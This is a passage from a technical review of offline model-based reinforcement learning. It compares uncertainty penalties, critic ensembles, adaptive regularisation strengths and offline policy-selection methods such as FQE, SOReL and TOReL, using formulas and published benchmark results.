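The models' true error can't be measured, so the practical version compares their predictions with each other. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this version as treating a state-action pair as unknown if the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold.

For rewards between −1 and 1, with κ = 1, Kidambi and colleagues prove that the learned policy's loss relative to the best policy is at most

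4γε/(1 − γ)² + 2E[γ^T]/(1 − γ),

plus terms for errors in planning and in the distribution of starting states. T is the time at which the best policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment. At γ = 0.99, the second term is about 73 if that happens after 100 steps and 1.3 if it happens after 500. The first term is about 40 even for a tolerance of 0.001, because the errors accumulate over a long horizon.

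A threshold and a graded penalty can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a shortcut would add 30 to the return but requires two uncertain steps, each with a score of 1. With λ = 5, MOPO subtracts at most 10 from the return, so the policy takes the shortcut. If MOReL's threshold is below 1, the first uncertain step leads to HALT, which carries a total penalty of 100 at κ = 1, so the policy avoids the shortcut. Yu and colleagues suggest that a potential benefit of the graded penalty is that the policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. This benefit depends on whether the policy can recover from those actions. If the first uncertain step would destroy the robot, HALT models the outcome more accurately.

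### Predicted noise and disagreement

The score that MOPO uses in practice does not directly measure disagreement. It is

max over i of ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖,

the largest amount of noise that any network predicts. MOReL's score is the largest difference between two networks' average predictions,

max over i, j of ‖μᵢ(s, a) − μⱼ(s, a)‖.

Later accounts sometimes fail to distinguish ensemble disagreement from predicted noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as epistemic and typically estimated by ensemble disagreement. That fits some later variants, but *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that the original work tried only the predicted-noise score.

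The two scores differ most when outcomes are random. If an action moves a robot left or right with equal probability, well-trained models will all predict the same very noisy outcome, so MOReL's score will be near zero and MOPO's will be high. The difference matters less in a deterministic simulator, where the noise that the networks learn to predict partly reflects their own errors and so can still indicate where a model is inaccurate.

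A third score, the ensemble variance, combines both quantities. For one component of the state, it is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the predicted means. If two networks predict 1 and 3, each with a variance of 0.25, the score is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Two networks that both predict 2 with a variance of 1.25 receive the same score, though they agree completely.

### Testing the scores on policies that exploit the model

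Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared these scores with the models' actual errors. In one test, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and evaluated them on data from other policies. In a second, more demanding test, they trained policies in the model without any penalty and selected the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real ones. They replayed those policies' rollouts in the simulator, one step at a time, to find the true next states.

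The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the squared prediction error.

| Score | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
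| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The last two scores also respond to disagreement, but they compare the networks' full probability distributions and depend on how well each network estimates its own noise. Lu and colleagues suspect this makes these scores fragile. The choice of disagreement measure therefore mattered much more here than the choice between disagreement and predicted noise.

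On HalfCheetah, every useful score did worse on the exploiting policies. Critics had the same problem, with random actions easier to detect than the ones an actor learns to choose. These correlations use individual steps, unlike Li and colleagues' correlation over six averages, so they are better evidence that a score can identify the riskier of two actions.

A penalty depends on the size of the score as well as its ranking, and the scores differed more in their linear correlation with error. On the other HalfCheetah datasets, this correlation was 0.55 for MOPO's score and 0.67 for the ensemble variance. The number of models also affects the scores differently. If the models' predictions of a single quantity are independent and Gaussian, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 2.06 standard deviations for four models and 3.08 for ten. Going from four to ten models would therefore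 make a fixed MOReL threshold about 50% stricter, while the ensemble standard deviation would barely change.

Model disagreement was better at finding prediction errors than at finding unfamiliar data. When Lu and colleagues used the ensemble standard deviation to detect the largest 10% of errors, the area under the curve was 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.79 for detecting the 10% of state-action pairs furthest from the dataset. Some distant pairs were easy to predict. A penalty on model disagreement lets the policy use those pairs, whereas a cloning penalty would pull the policy away from them however accurate the model was.

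### Longer rollouts with larger penalties

Lu and colleagues also found that errors often appeared as spikes rather than growing steadily along a rollout. After a spike, the rollout could return to states the model predicted well. Longer rollouts were more likely to contain a spike, but a penalty that detected it could make the rest of the rollout usable.

They used an automated search to choose the score, the number of models, λ and k for each of 12 locomotion datasets. The best k ranged from 5 to 47 and was above 30 on six datasets, whereas MOPO had used 1 or 5. On Hopper-medium, the search chose a k of 42 and a λ of 37, and performance rose from 17.3 to 69.3. Average performance over all 12 datasets rose from 34.2 for their implementation of MOPO to 65.2. For the score, the search chose an ensemble standard deviation or variance on nine datasets and MOPO's predicted noise on the other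 three. These results are an estimate of what good settings can achieve, because they tuned the settings separately for each dataset.

A simpler version comes closer to a rule that adapts to uncertainty. It used the ensemble standard deviation, a rollout length k of 20 and the same penalty target on every dataset. It adjusted λ during training to meet that target, much as SAC adjusts the weight on its entropy bonus. This version averaged 49.0, 43% above MOPO. The experiment changed the uncertainty measure, the rollout length and the way of setting λ together, so the gain cannot be attributed to the adaptation alone.

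### Training with a perfect model

If model errors are the main problem, a perfect model should solve it. Sims, Lu and colleagues tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the simulator and keeping the short rollouts. A perfect model of these deterministic tasks has no predicted noise and no disagreement, so the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and similar methods are all zero, and one run represents all of them.

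The table compares MOBILE, a strong method that penalises model uncertainty, with RAVL, the paper's own method, which uses an ensemble of critics instead. Each figure is the average score over the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
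| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

MOBILE performed far worse on Hopper and Walker2d with a perfect model. Sims and colleagues write in their abstract that existing methods "completely fail", but this overstates the result for HalfCheetah, where the score hardly changed on two of the three datasets.

### States at the edge of reach

Their explanation concerns where rollouts stop. Suppose the recorded states are positions 0 to 10 along a corridor, the policy can move at most 1 unit per step, and rollouts last k = 5 steps. A rollout can reach position 14.5 only on its last step. The position then appears as a next state s′, and its estimated value enters the critic's target. But no rollout continues from there, so the critic never trains on an action taken at 14.5. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if a rollout can reach it at step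 k but no policy can reach it sooner.

The critic has to extrapolate at such a state, as it does for unsupported actions. If it overestimates the value, the policy learns to favour actions that lead there, and the error spreads to earlier states through the targets. An error of e at the last state adds γ^(k−t) e to the estimate at step t, so with k = 5 and γ = 0.99, about 96% of the error reaches step 1. More rollouts do not help, because they stop after the same number of steps.

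Two checks support this explanation over model error. On Walker2d-medium-expert, training with a learned model and no penalty produced value estimates above 10¹⁰. The predicted rewards could not account for estimates that large, which at γ = 0.99 would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step. The policy's rewards in the model averaged 3.96, the same as in the real environment.

The other check used a two-dimensional task with known dynamics, 10-step rollouts and 30-step episodes. Performance improved for about 25 epochs, then the policy began to head towards unvisited states. After about 160 epochs it reached the edge and performance collapsed. Training succeeded when Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states only, although these made up just 0.4% of the states the policy visited.

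The perfect-model test is somewhat artificial, since someone with a perfect simulator would have no reason to stop after a few steps. It isolates the effect of short rollouts but does not show how much they contribute to the trouble with a learned model. The effect may also help explain why Lu and colleagues benefited from long rollouts. As k increases, the policy can continue from more of the states it reaches, so fewer should lie at the edge.

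### Why an ensemble of critics repairs it

RAVL removes the model penalty and trains its critics as EDAC does, with a shared minimum target and the extra term on their gradients. It needed ten critics on every locomotion dataset except Hopper-medium-expert, where it used 30. The critics train on states from every earlier step of the rollouts, so they tend to agree there. They have no training data at edge-of-reach states, so they disagree and taking the minimum lowers the value. In the two-dimensional task, the variance among critics was much higher at these states than elsewhere.

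Taking the minimum over the critics' value estimates has a different effect with a learned environment model than without one. SAC-N and EDAC use no model, and their recorded actions come from the behaviour policy, so the critics disagree about actions unlike the recorded ones. In RAVL, the model rollouts contain the current policy's own actions, so even unrecorded actions can have training data. The critics then disagree mostly about unfamiliar states, and the policy is free to move further from the behaviour policy.

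This freedom helped on some datasets. RAVL scored 78.7 to EDAC's 65.9 on HalfCheetah-medium, but 90.6 to EDAC's 101.6 on Hopper-medium. Over all 12 locomotion datasets, RAVL averaged 77.3, EDAC 76.0 and MOBILE 80.0. With learned models, critic disagreement worked about as well as model disagreement. It had a clear advantage only when the model was perfect, and for that test Sims and colleagues retuned the strength of EDAC's term, whereas MOBILE's penalty could not be tuned.

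### Model disagreement or value disagreement?

Sims and colleagues argue that penalties on model uncertainty work largely by accident, because models are less certain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. As this argument predicts, MOPO's penalty correlated positively with the variance among RAVL's critics on three datasets (0.49, 0.43 and 0.27). But one quantity explains at most a quarter of the variation in the other, so the two signals are far from interchangeable.

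Model disagreement and critic disagreement can each miss errors that the other detects. If the learned models are perfect, they don't disagree, even when the critic's values for states at the edge of the rollouts' reach are unreliable. Critic disagreement can be low when the model is wrong, because the critics train on its rollouts as if they were real data. In the example of the leaning robot, the model wrongly predicts that a 40° lean is fast. Every critic trains on that prediction, and with enough rollouts they will all give the lean a high value. An ensemble of models might disagree about the lean, unless all of them extrapolate the same way.

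Models can also disagree about things that don't affect the return. Two models may differ widely about where a kicked pebble lands, which would raise MOReL's score but leave the robot's future reward unchanged. G contains the value function because an error in the next state matters only if it changes the value. Disagreement among critics is in units of value, as is α in the KL formula, whereas disagreement among models is in units of the state and needs a conversion factor.

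The better signal therefore depends on the likely source of error. When rollouts are short and the model is accurate, the main risk is error in the critics' values at the edge, but when rollouts are long and the model is inaccurate, the main risk is error in the model's predictions. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models of the standard benchmarks are very accurate, which favours using disagreement among critics. The two signals can also be used together. On a benchmark where the policy sees only images, Sims and colleagues found that RAVL did better with a penalty on model disagreement than without it.

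An easy way to diagnose the problem is to compare the value estimates with the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, which no true value can exceed. If the critics' estimates far exceed this bound while the rewards in the rollouts look normal, the problem is in the critics' targets, and a better model will not fix it.

### Practising in world models for real robots

Recent robotics papers differ in how much they guard against model errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) follows MOPO in subtracting a penalty for epistemic uncertainty from the predicted rewards. It trains the model to predict whole sequences and trains the policy with PPO, an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.

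In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) use long rollouts without a penalty for model uncertainty or an ensemble of critics. They freeze a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into robot actions, and train a small network to choose the noise, so the robot can only perform actions that the frozen policy could already produce. They train this network with PPO inside a single learned world model. Rollouts can last 144 steps (36 blocks of four actions) in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm operates drawers, sliders and lights.

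Their main protection against model error is a cloning term,

α × average of ‖a(s, μ(s)) − a(s, w₀)‖²,

where μ(s) is the chosen noise, w₀ is random noise, and a(s, w) is the action that the frozen policy produces from noise w. Averaging over w₀ gives the squared distance from the frozen policy's mean action plus a constant. The term therefore acts like the cloning penalty in TD3+BC, with the frozen policy in place of the recorded actions.

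Tharwat and colleagues compared two values of α on one CALVIN task, turning off a light bulb. With α = 0.05, the policy learned faster and reached a higher final success rate. With α = 0.005, they report that the policy could exploit the world model or find shortcuts, and then perform poorly in the actual simulator. So restricting the policy to actions the frozen policy could produce did not by itself prevent exploitation. The evidence is limited to one simulated task and two settings. The reward came from a learned classifier of task completion, and the comparison does not separate errors in the classifier from errors in the predicted motion.

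With α = 0.05, adapting the policy to each task separately, entirely in the world model, raised average success on eight CALVIN tasks from 63.7% to 79.8%. DiWA, a 2025 method that changes all the policy's weights in the same world model, reached 79.2%. On a physical robot arm, success on three tasks rose by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points. Each policy had only 20 trials per task, so the 20-point gain alone could be chance, but the average gain of 30 points is well above the likely error of about 8 points.

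Long rollouts with so little protection require a model that covers the task. The model for the physical robot had trained on six hours of a person operating that robot. For LIBERO-90, another simulated benchmark, Tharwat and colleagues had only a general-purpose world model that had never seen the tasks, so they first tested it by replaying expert actions in it. They trained one policy to imitate the imagined results and another to imitate the real demonstrations, then ran both in the simulator. The policy trained on imagined data succeeded 19.6% of the time, and the policy trained on real demonstrations succeeded 74.9% of the time. On four sets of tasks that the model had trained on, the two policies scored within about seven points of each other. They therefore trained the LIBERO-90 policies in the simulator.

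This test measures a model's errors more directly than disagreement does, but it requires running policies in the environment and gives only one result for a whole set of tasks. Disagreement between several world models could be used to vary α from state to state without those runs. Tharwat and colleagues used a single world model, so they had no disagreement to measure, and they used the same α in every state.

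## What other ways are there to choose the strength?

The simplest alternative to setting α from disagreement is a constant tuned separately for each dataset, and ReBRAC shows how well this can work. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReBRAC, which extends TD3+BC with small design choices from later algorithms.

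### Two constants for each dataset

ReBRAC has one strength for the actor and another for the critic. The actor maximises Q(s, π(s)) − α₁(π(s) − a)², as in TD3+BC. The critic's target also contains a penalty:

y = r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α₂(a′ − â′)²],

where a′ is the policy's next action and â′ is the recorded next action. TD3+BC charges the actor only for leaving the data at the present step, whereas this target lowers the value of actions that lead to departures later. If α₂ is 0.1 and the squared distance is 0.1 at every step, the value falls by 0.99 in total at γ = 0.99. Like TD3+BC, ReBRAC normalises Q in the actor's objective. But α₂ is in units of reward, so multiplying every reward by ten would change its effect.

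The other changes include a third hidden layer, normalisation between the critic's layers, larger batches on locomotion tasks and a γ of 0.999 on antmaze. ReBRAC averaged 81.2 on 18 locomotion datasets, 76.8 on six antmaze datasets and 58.6 on 12 datasets for a simulated robot hand. TD3+BC averaged 70.3, 28.7 and 49.9 after the same kind of tuning, so tuning α alone does not explain ReBRAC's results.

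### The hidden cost of tuning

Tarasov and colleagues trained policies with each candidate pair of strengths on four random seeds, ran them in the simulator and kept the pair that performed best. They then trained ten policies with that pair on new seeds and reported their scores. The new seeds keep a lucky training run from inflating the result, but choosing the strengths still depends on running policies in the simulator.

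Testing 20 candidate strengths on four seeds, for ten episodes of 1,000 steps each, takes 800,000 steps, almost as many as the million records in a typical locomotion dataset. An agent could have learned from those steps directly.

In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) object that such trials mostly go undocumented. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Behavioral Supervisor Tuning*, Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024) point out that nearly all of the strongest recent methods they compare against were tuned for each dataset to get their reported scores. Older methods such as TD3+BC, CQL and IQL use one setting for a whole group of tasks. In *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2025) ran ReBRAC with a single configuration on every dataset, and its performance dropped severely.

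### Learning the balance one step ahead

Jing and colleagues' own method, ASPC, learns the strength during training. It multiplies the value term in TD3+BC by a coefficient w, so α = 1/w, and w starts at 2.5. Let q be the average normalised value of the actor's actions and b the cloning loss. The actor, with weights θ, takes a gradient step of size η on −wq + b:

θ̃ = θ + η(w∇q − ∇b).

The new weights depend on w, with derivative η∇q. ASPC then calculates a second loss L at θ̃ and changes w to reduce it, using

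dL/dw = η ∇q(θ) · ∇L(θ̃).

The weight w rises when moving the actor towards higher value estimates would reduce L. The main part of L is the same combined loss, −wq + b, with w held constant. Two further terms penalise sudden changes in the average value estimate and the cloning loss.

In one dimension, let x be the actor's distance from the recorded action, with q = x and b = x². The combined loss is lowest at x = w/2. If the actor is further out than that, w falls and the constraint tightens, while if it is closer in, w rises. This fits Jing and colleagues' observation that w usually fell early in training, while the actor was still poor, and grew later. But once the actor has fully adjusted and the critic has stopped changing, w stops changing too, whatever its value. The final strength therefore depends on the path of training, including the starting value of w and the learning rates.

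The final values of the strength α look sensible. They were near 10 on the robot hand tasks, whose data are narrow, and below 0.1 on the mazes. Beeson and Montana's hand-set constants for TD3-BC-N followed a similar pattern.

With one configuration for all 39 datasets and four seeds each, ASPC averaged 77.9, compared with 74.8 for ReBRAC with constants tuned for each dataset. The whole advantage comes from three datasets in which a ball moves through a maze. ASPC averaged 147.2 on these and ReBRAC 96.7, with standard deviations across seeds of 17 to 62 points. On the other 36 datasets, ReBRAC averaged 72.9 and ASPC 72.0. Roughly matching ReBRAC without tuning for each dataset is useful, but these results don't establish that ASPC is better.

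Jing and colleagues also tested whether the strength needs to change during training by training TD3+BC with ASPC's critic architecture and α fixed at the value ASPC had reached on the same dataset. This averaged 71.8, about six points less than ASPC. The gap was 2.8 points on locomotion and 10.4 on antmaze. Changing w linearly from 2.5 to its final value did worse than the fixed setting, averaging 66.7, so how w changes during training matters. However, a direct search might have found a better constant than the final value.

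They describe their other baseline as TD3+BC with w fixed at 2.5 and the improved critic, but its averages on locomotion, antmaze and the robot hand (70.3, 28.7 and 49.9) are exactly those that Tarasov and colleagues published for TD3+BC tuned on each dataset. In the main results, TD3+BC also has the same scores for Hopper as for Walker2d on three types of dataset, which suggests a copying error. The reported 36.6% improvement over the fixed setting is therefore unreliable.

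ASPC does not measure how well the data support a value estimate. Its theory gives a lower bound on the improvement from each step, but that bound has no term for critic error. If the critic overestimates unsupported actions, following its slope appears to reduce the loss, and w can rise. The improved critic architecture is therefore essential. With the original one, value estimates often became far too high and training failed.

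### A likelihood threshold in each state

ASPC applies one strength to every state. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, instead train a network to output α(s), as CURE does, but base it on the policy's distance from the recorded actions. The network minimises the average over the data of

α(s)[log π(a|s) − C(s)],

where C(s) is the log-likelihood of an action n standard deviations from the policy's mean. For a one-dimensional Gaussian policy, the bracket equals (n² − z²)/2, where z is the recorded action's distance from the mean in standard deviations. If z is below n, the network lowers α(s), and if z is above n, it raises α(s).

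During training, n increases steadily, which loosens the constraint on the policy. The updates to α stop once the bracket is positive on average. Both features reduce the risk that α keeps rising, as it did in BEAR.

The same coefficient can control CQL, which penalises value estimates. If π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)), then

log Σ exp(Q(b)) − Q(a) = −log π(a).

The left side is CQL's penalty for a recorded action a, and the right side is a cloning loss. Raising the coefficient on this term makes the recorded actions more likely in both kinds of algorithm.

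Staying close to every recorded action would preserve the bad ones as well as the good. Luo and colleagues therefore apply the constraint only to trajectories with high returns. When these trajectories cover too little of the dataset, they first train IQL's value networks and use them to judge the relative value of the recorded actions. They report that the method significantly outperforms earlier ones on D4RL, offline and when training continues in the environment.

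One of their reasons for varying α is that value estimates are more trustworthy where data are dense. But the rule, like BEAR's, depends on distance, not on the number of records. It also depends on the policy's standard deviation, so the constraint can loosen because the policy becomes less precise. Suppose the recorded action lies 0.3 from the mean and n is 2. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives z = 3, which raises α, while a standard deviation of 0.3 gives z = 1, which lowers it.

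### Closeness to any recorded action

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt measure whether the data contain something like the policy's action. Before training the policy, their algorithm, TD3-BST, trains a Morse network f(s, a), which should return an action unchanged if the dataset contains it in that state. The score is

M(s, a) = K(f(s, a), a),

where K equals 1 when its two inputs match and falls towards 0 as they move apart. One choice is K(x, y) = exp(−λ²‖x − y‖²/2), in which a larger λ makes the score fall faster. Training raises the score at recorded actions and lowers it at random ones. The strength is then

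α(s) = exp((1 − M(s, π(s)))/μ) − 1,

where μ is a fixed parameter. With μ = 0.5, α is 0 at a score of 1, 1.7 at a score of 0.5 and 6.4 at a score of 0.

This helps when people have recorded several good actions for the same state. In the earlier example of demonstrations that pass an obstacle on either side, a policy that already passes on the left has a score near 1, so the demonstrations on the right barely affect it. In an experiment with four clusters of actions, ordinary imitation chose an action outside all of them, while imitation weighted by the score chose an action inside one.

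The score doesn't depend on how often an action occurs. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt see this as an advantage, because a rare good action keeps a score of 1. But an action seen once with a lucky reward also gets α = 0, so the policy follows its value estimate with no regularisation. Disagreement that comes only from random initial weights has the same problem. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt present 1 − M as epistemic uncertainty, but it measures whether the data contain an action, not how precisely they determine its value.

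They derive the weight on cloning from a problem that minimises this uncertainty while limiting the distance from the behaviour policy β. The solution is proportional to β(a) exp(−C/μ), where C is the uncertainty. Their formula instead has a plus sign in the exponent, so the rule is better understood as a heuristic.

To test the rule with a different critic, Srinivasan and Knottenbelt used it to train the policy in IQL. The average antmaze score rose from 62.0 to 71.0, with the largest gain, from 35.2 to 55.4, on one of the two hardest datasets. The change also replaced weighted imitation with direct maximisation of the value estimate, so part of the gain may not come from varying α.

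The table compares published averages on the datasets these methods have in common. TD3-BC-N is Beeson and Montana's version of TD3+BC with ten critics.

| Method | What sets α | Nine locomotion datasets | Six antmaze datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | One constant | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| ReBRAC | Two constants per dataset | 88.5 | 76.8 |
| ASPC | Learning during training | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| TD3-BST | Closeness to recorded actions | 91.2 | 87.9 |
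| TD3-BC-N | One constant per task | 92.3 | 85.5 |

UNIQ, which responds to disagreement, averaged 85.2 on the nine locomotion datasets. The methods differ in their networks, training lengths and numbers of seeds, so gaps of a few points mean little. But a constant α with ten critics did about as well as the best adaptive rules, so adapting α may not be the main source of their gains.

### Choosing among finished policies

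A different approach is to train a policy with each candidate strength and then choose one. If running them in the environment is possible, a bandit algorithm can reduce the number of trials. It treats each policy as an option and repeatedly runs the one with the highest upper confidence bound, such as

average return + c √(log t / n),

where t is the total number of episodes so far, n is the number for that policy, and c controls exploration. The bonus for uncertainty is the opposite of pessimism, but it suits this setting because new trials correct overestimates.

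Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) needs no trials. For each finished policy, it trains a new critic towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) and averages that critic's estimates over starting states. The policy stays fixed, so it isn't updated towards actions the new critic overestimates. But π(s′) may still be an action the data doesn't support, and choosing the policy with the highest estimate again favours overestimates.

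Paine and colleagues studied selection by FQE in 2020. According to Fellows and colleagues, the 2020 results show substantial overestimation in several domains, and Paine and colleagues had to tune FQE's own settings in the environment.

### Posterior information loss

Fellows and colleagues evaluate policies with an ensemble of environment models. They treat the ensemble as a sample from a Bayesian posterior over possible environments. Let P*(s, a) be the true distribution of the reward and next state, and P_θ(s, a) the distribution predicted by model θ. The posterior information loss (PIL) of a policy π is

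I(π) = E[KL(P*(s, a) ‖ P_θ(s, a))],

averaged over models from the posterior and over the states and actions that π would visit in the real environment. The average gives early steps more weight, because errors there affect more of what follows.

Regret is how much less the learned policy earns than the best one. Let R = (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ) be the largest possible regret. Fellows and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest expected return under the posterior has a regret of at most

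2R √(1 − exp(−I/(1 − γ))),

where I is the largest PIL of any policy. The proof has four steps:

1. The regret is at most twice the largest gap, over all policies, between the true return and the return expected under the posterior.
2. That gap is at most R times a discounted average of the total variation distance between real and predicted histories.
3. The total variation distance is at most √(1 − exp(−KL)), a result known as the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality.
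4. The KL divergence between histories is the sum of the divergences at each step, and its discounted average is at most I/(1 − γ).

The bound is a useful guarantee only when I is very small. At γ = 0.99, it falls below R, the regret of the worst possible policy, only if I is under about 0.003. For the bound to guarantee regret of at most a tenth of R, I must be about 0.000025 or less. Fellows and colleagues use the PIL mainly to compare models and to judge when to trust them.

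If the models predict Gaussian outcomes with the same known noise, the PIL is the sum of the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction and the variance of the members' predictions around that average, each divided by twice the noise variance. The PIL therefore includes the disagreement between environment models that MOReL uses to trigger its halt state, plus the error that all the models share.

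For example, suppose three models predict a next position of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the true mean is 2.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The error part is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and the disagreement part is about 0.013, so the models agree closely on a wrong prediction. Fellows and colleagues choose the models' settings to make the PIL small and its two parts roughly equal. This rules out ensembles like this one.

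Measuring the error part requires real outcomes, which exist only for recorded actions. Fellows and colleagues therefore estimate it on the dataset, although the definition refers to the states and actions the policy visits. The two parts can match on the data even when every model makes the same mistake about an unsupported action.

### How SOReL predicts returns

Their algorithm SOReL learns a policy and predicts its return without any trials:

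1. It trains an ensemble of environment models with randomised priors, and uses the PIL to choose the models' settings.
2. It trains a policy on rollouts in models drawn from the ensemble. The policy has a memory, so it can adapt as it finds out which model fits.
3. It runs the policy in the models and takes the median return as the prediction. The spread of returns indicates how reliable the prediction is.
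4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with different policy settings and keeps those with the highest predicted return.

The median limits the influence of a few extreme models. If five models predict returns of 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050 and 4,000, the mean is 1,580 but the median is 1,000. The median does not help if most of the models share an error.

Fellows and colleagues tested SOReL on five simulated tasks with three seeds each. They collected the datasets themselves to ensure varied behaviour and broad coverage, which makes the problem easier than it would be with narrow data. They reset the policy's memory at every step for the comparison with FQE, which can't evaluate a policy with memory.

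| Task | SOReL's average absolute error | FQE's average absolute error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 120 | 470 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | 70 | 550 | 0.13 |

They summarise this as less than a quarter of FQE's average error. That is true of the two tasks combined, where the ratio is 0.19, but not of HalfCheetah alone. The HalfCheetah figures also cover only dataset sizes at which the PIL was well calibrated. This filter is a legitimate part of the method because users can apply it without running the policy, but it excludes the cases in which SOReL's predictions were least reliable. SOReL's wrong predictions tended to be too low, which is safer than being too high.

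Across different policy settings, the correlation between predicted and real returns was 0.93 on HalfCheetah and 0.70 on Hopper. If predicted and real returns are both normally distributed, choosing the policy with the highest predicted return out of 20 at a correlation of 0.70 gives a real return 1.3 standard deviations above the candidates' average, compared with 1.87 for a perfect choice.

### How TOReL tunes other algorithms

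TOReL applies the same idea to existing algorithms. For ReBRAC, it trains a policy on the dataset with each candidate pair of strengths, runs every policy in the ensemble of models, and selects the pair with the highest median return. It chooses IQL's settings the same way. Neither ReBRAC nor IQL uses the models in training. For MOPO and MOReL, which train with the models, TOReL also uses the PIL to choose the models' settings.

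The predictions need only rank the candidates correctly, so an error that adds 500 to every predicted return doesn't change the choice. Choosing from a short list is also less likely to exploit errors in the models than training a policy in them. But a weakly regularised candidate could still rank first if all the models overestimate the results of its unsupported actions.

On 18 of 28 tuning tasks, predicted and real returns had a statistically significant correlation above 0.5. Fellows and colleagues also compared TOReL with FQE and three other estimators on ten tasks, pairing IQL and ReBRAC each with five D4RL datasets. Predicted and real returns had such a correlation on six tasks for TOReL, four for FQE and at most one for each of the other estimators. On every dataset, the settings TOReL chose did at least as well as those the other methods chose. These results have no error bars because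 repeating about 2,000 experiments would have taken too many resources. TOReL's lead over FQE of six tasks to four could easily be chance.

They also found that a bandit search over ReBRAC's settings needed 16,000 steps in the environment to match TOReL on HalfCheetah, 36,000 on Hopper, 7,700 on the pen task and 5,000 on a task in which the robot hand uses a hammer. On Walker2d, the search did not match TOReL within its budget.

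A robot that takes 20 steps a second completes 36,000 steps in half an hour, so a bandit search may be the simpler choice where trials are safe. TOReL is more valuable where even one episode with a bad policy could injure a patient or break a machine.

### What the theory assumes

Fellows and colleagues also prove that expected regret shrinks in proportion to √(d/((1 − γ)N)), where d is the number of model parameters and N the number of records. The full bound contains an unknown constant. If it is 1, a model with 100,000 parameters at γ = 0.99 needs about 35 million records before the bound falls below R.

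The theorem assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the true environment exactly. Fellows and colleagues call this their strictest assumption, and they relax it in an extension that allows for imperfect models. The theorem also needs a smooth likelihood, a prior that covers all parameter values, and a finite number of best parameter settings, each separate from the others. Large neural networks seldom meet the last condition because many of their parameters are redundant.

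The condition on sampling seems more serious for offline learning. As the dataset grows, averages over its records must converge to averages over the states and actions that π visits. If a different policy collected the data, they generally converge to that policy's averages instead. The condition therefore excludes much of the difficulty that makes regularisation necessary. The regret bound also uses the largest PIL of any policy, and one dataset can't match the distributions of all policies at once. It might be enough for the data to cover every policy's path to some extent, but the constant would then depend on how good the coverage was.

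### Requirements and missing comparisons

The methods differ in what someone has to supply and in how much extra work they need.

| Method | What someone must supply | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | Trials in the environment | A policy for every candidate and seed |
| ASPC | A starting strength, learning rates and a stable critic | Almost none if w changes at every 30th actor update |
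| Selective state-adaptive regularisation | A range for n and a rule for selecting good data | A coefficient network, and sometimes IQL's value networks |
| TD3-BST | λ and μ | About 10 minutes for the Morse network, then 15% more policy training time |
| FQE | Candidate settings, and settings for FQE itself | A policy and a new critic for every candidate |
| Bandit search | Candidate settings and trials in the environment | A policy for every candidate, then thousands of steps |
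| TOReL | Candidate settings and data that cover what the candidates do | A policy for every candidate, and an ensemble of models |

Using a single configuration still requires some tuning. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt compared scores on the antmaze tasks to find the best λ for those same tasks, which was half the number of action dimensions. It is uncertain whether such defaults suit a new problem, and Jing and colleagues name tests on real-world data as future work.

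None of these comparisons isolated the choice of signal. Jing and colleagues compared ASPC with five other algorithms, none of which sets α from disagreement. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt compared TD3-BST with MSG, which uses disagreement to lower value estimates rather than to set α. They also found that giving TD3-BST ten independently trained critics moderately improved its antmaze scores, but they did not use those critics' disagreement to set α. A direct test would keep the critics fixed and calculate α from their disagreement, from the Morse score and from the likelihood threshold in turn.

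The most useful comparison in practice would be between ReBRAC tuned by TOReL and a method with one configuration, such as ASPC or TD3-BST. Fellows and colleagues tested TOReL only against other ways of selecting settings, so their results don't show whether searching over many trained policies chooses a better strength than a rule that adjusts α within a single training run.

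## How is this like overoptimising a reward model?

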